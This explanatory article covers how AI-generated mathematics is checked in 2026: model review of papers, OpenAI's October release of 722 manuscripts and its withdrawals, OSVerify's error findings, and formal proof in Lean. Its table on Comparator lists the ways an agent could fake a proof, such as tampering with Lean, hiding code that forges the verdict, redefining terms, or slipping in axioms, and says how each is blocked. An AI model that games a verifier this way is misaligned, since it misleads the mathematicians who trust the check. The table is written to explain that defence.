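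Castillo-Ramirez likes this use of models because a specific objection takes minutes to check. If a model flags a lemma as false for $n = 2$ and shows why, a mathematician can work out that case, whereas certifying a whole paper could take weeks. But the papers without a flag may contain errors too, and this trial can't show how many the models missed. All five flags were correct, but with so few flags, the true rate of false alarms could still be fairly high.

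### OpenAI's October release

The largest public test of these checks began on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts containing its model's results on 372 of about 4,000 problems. About half of the manuscripts were unverified, and none name human authors. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

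OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to an internal frontier model. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study about how to release them and published rules for revising and citing the papers. It also promised better citations and exposition in future releases.

The first corrections came within a day, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. A model that builds new papers on its own earlier ones can therefore carry a false step into the later ones.

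OpenAI revised another fourteen manuscripts. 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, says the revisions repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified assumptions and dependencies, and fixed one outdated citation. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company welcomes scrutiny, tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws papers it can't fix. The Association for Human Mathematics, a group that campaigns to protect mathematics from AI, replied that mathematicians had not asked for this work, and urged them to stop cooperating with OpenAI.

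OSVerify's results suggest that far more manuscripts than those 17 need some correction. Running on GPT-6 Astra, it reviewed eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems and, according to Nie and colleagues, found a nontrivial mistake in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own models had missed. The main conclusions of all eleven papers still held after revision.

The two figures measure different things, because OpenAI's count covers what it corrected in the first days, while OSVerify closely examined a few papers that were not chosen at random. A nontrivial mistake in a proof also need not threaten the theorem, and Castillo-Ramirez's trial shows that published papers by human authors contain such mistakes too. Still, eleven out of eleven makes it unlikely that the other manuscripts are mostly free of them. The conclusions held up, which is some comfort to a reader who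 wants to know whether a theorem is true, but someone who wants to reuse a lemma from the middle of a proof has more reason to worry.

### How Comparator blocks cheating

About two-fifths of the 372 results came with a complete Lean proof. For those, readers don't have to trust a language model's opinion of the argument, but they do have to trust that the file proves what it appears to prove. Lean is also a programming language, so a dishonest submission can look like a proof in several ways.

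Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean, is designed on the assumption that the submitter is trying to cheat. It takes a trusted copy of the statement and an untrusted proof as input. Adamczewski and Bloom use it in FrontierMath Erdős and explain how it and the surrounding set-up defeat each kind of attack.

| Attempted cheat | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| Altering the agent's own copy of Lean or its library | Only the text of the proof leaves the agent's container, and Comparator checks it with a clean copy of Lean |
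| Hiding code that runs during compilation and fakes the verdict | The code runs in a sandbox that restricts what it can write, and Comparator computes the verdict outside |
| Proving a theorem that merely resembles the conjecture | The statement must be identical to the trusted one |
| Redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial | Every definition behind the statement must match as well |
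| Assuming the result as an axiom, or leaving a gap with Lean's placeholder "sorry" | Comparator allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and the placeholder counts as another |
| Switching off Lean's own check or slipping in unchecked claims | Comparator runs the whole proof through Lean's kernel again from the start |

The kernel is the small program that checks each step. A reader still has to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox, as well as the human judgement that the formal statement means what the problem's author intended.

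*Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026) shows how a mathematician can use such a check. The paper builds on one of OpenAI's October manuscripts, but its author relied on the Lean proof rather than the text. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the new Lean files and set up Comparator under the author's direction. They also ran the proof through nanoda, a second, independently written kernel, so that they could rely less on Lean's own. The author had no part in OpenAI's work and didn't need to know how reliable its model was.

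### What formal proof costs

Lean rejects essentially every invalid proof, but it also can't accept a valid argument that nobody has managed to write in Lean. In practice, the share of valid proofs it misses depends on how hard they are to formalise.

Some of the difficulty of formalising a proof comes from gaps in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. If Mathlib lacks the standard results that a proof cites, the model has to prove them itself, and Adamczewski and Bloom warn that this can take more work than formalising the new argument. Some conjectures can't be formalised at all because Mathlib lacks the definitions needed to state them.

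The resulting files are also long. The Lean library behind the Navier–Stokes proof without a force has about 600,000 lines, according to Liu, and nobody is likely to learn much mathematics from reading it.

A review by OSVerify takes one to five hours by Liu's estimate, and uses less than a tenth of the weekly allowance on a paid plan. It therefore makes sense to run such a review before attempting a formal proof, which would be wasted on an argument that a model can already show to be wrong. Castillo-Ramirez thinks that for most papers a certificate is more than mathematicians need. A formal proof is easier to justify when other work will depend on the theorem, or when there are far more proofs than referees, as with the October manuscripts.
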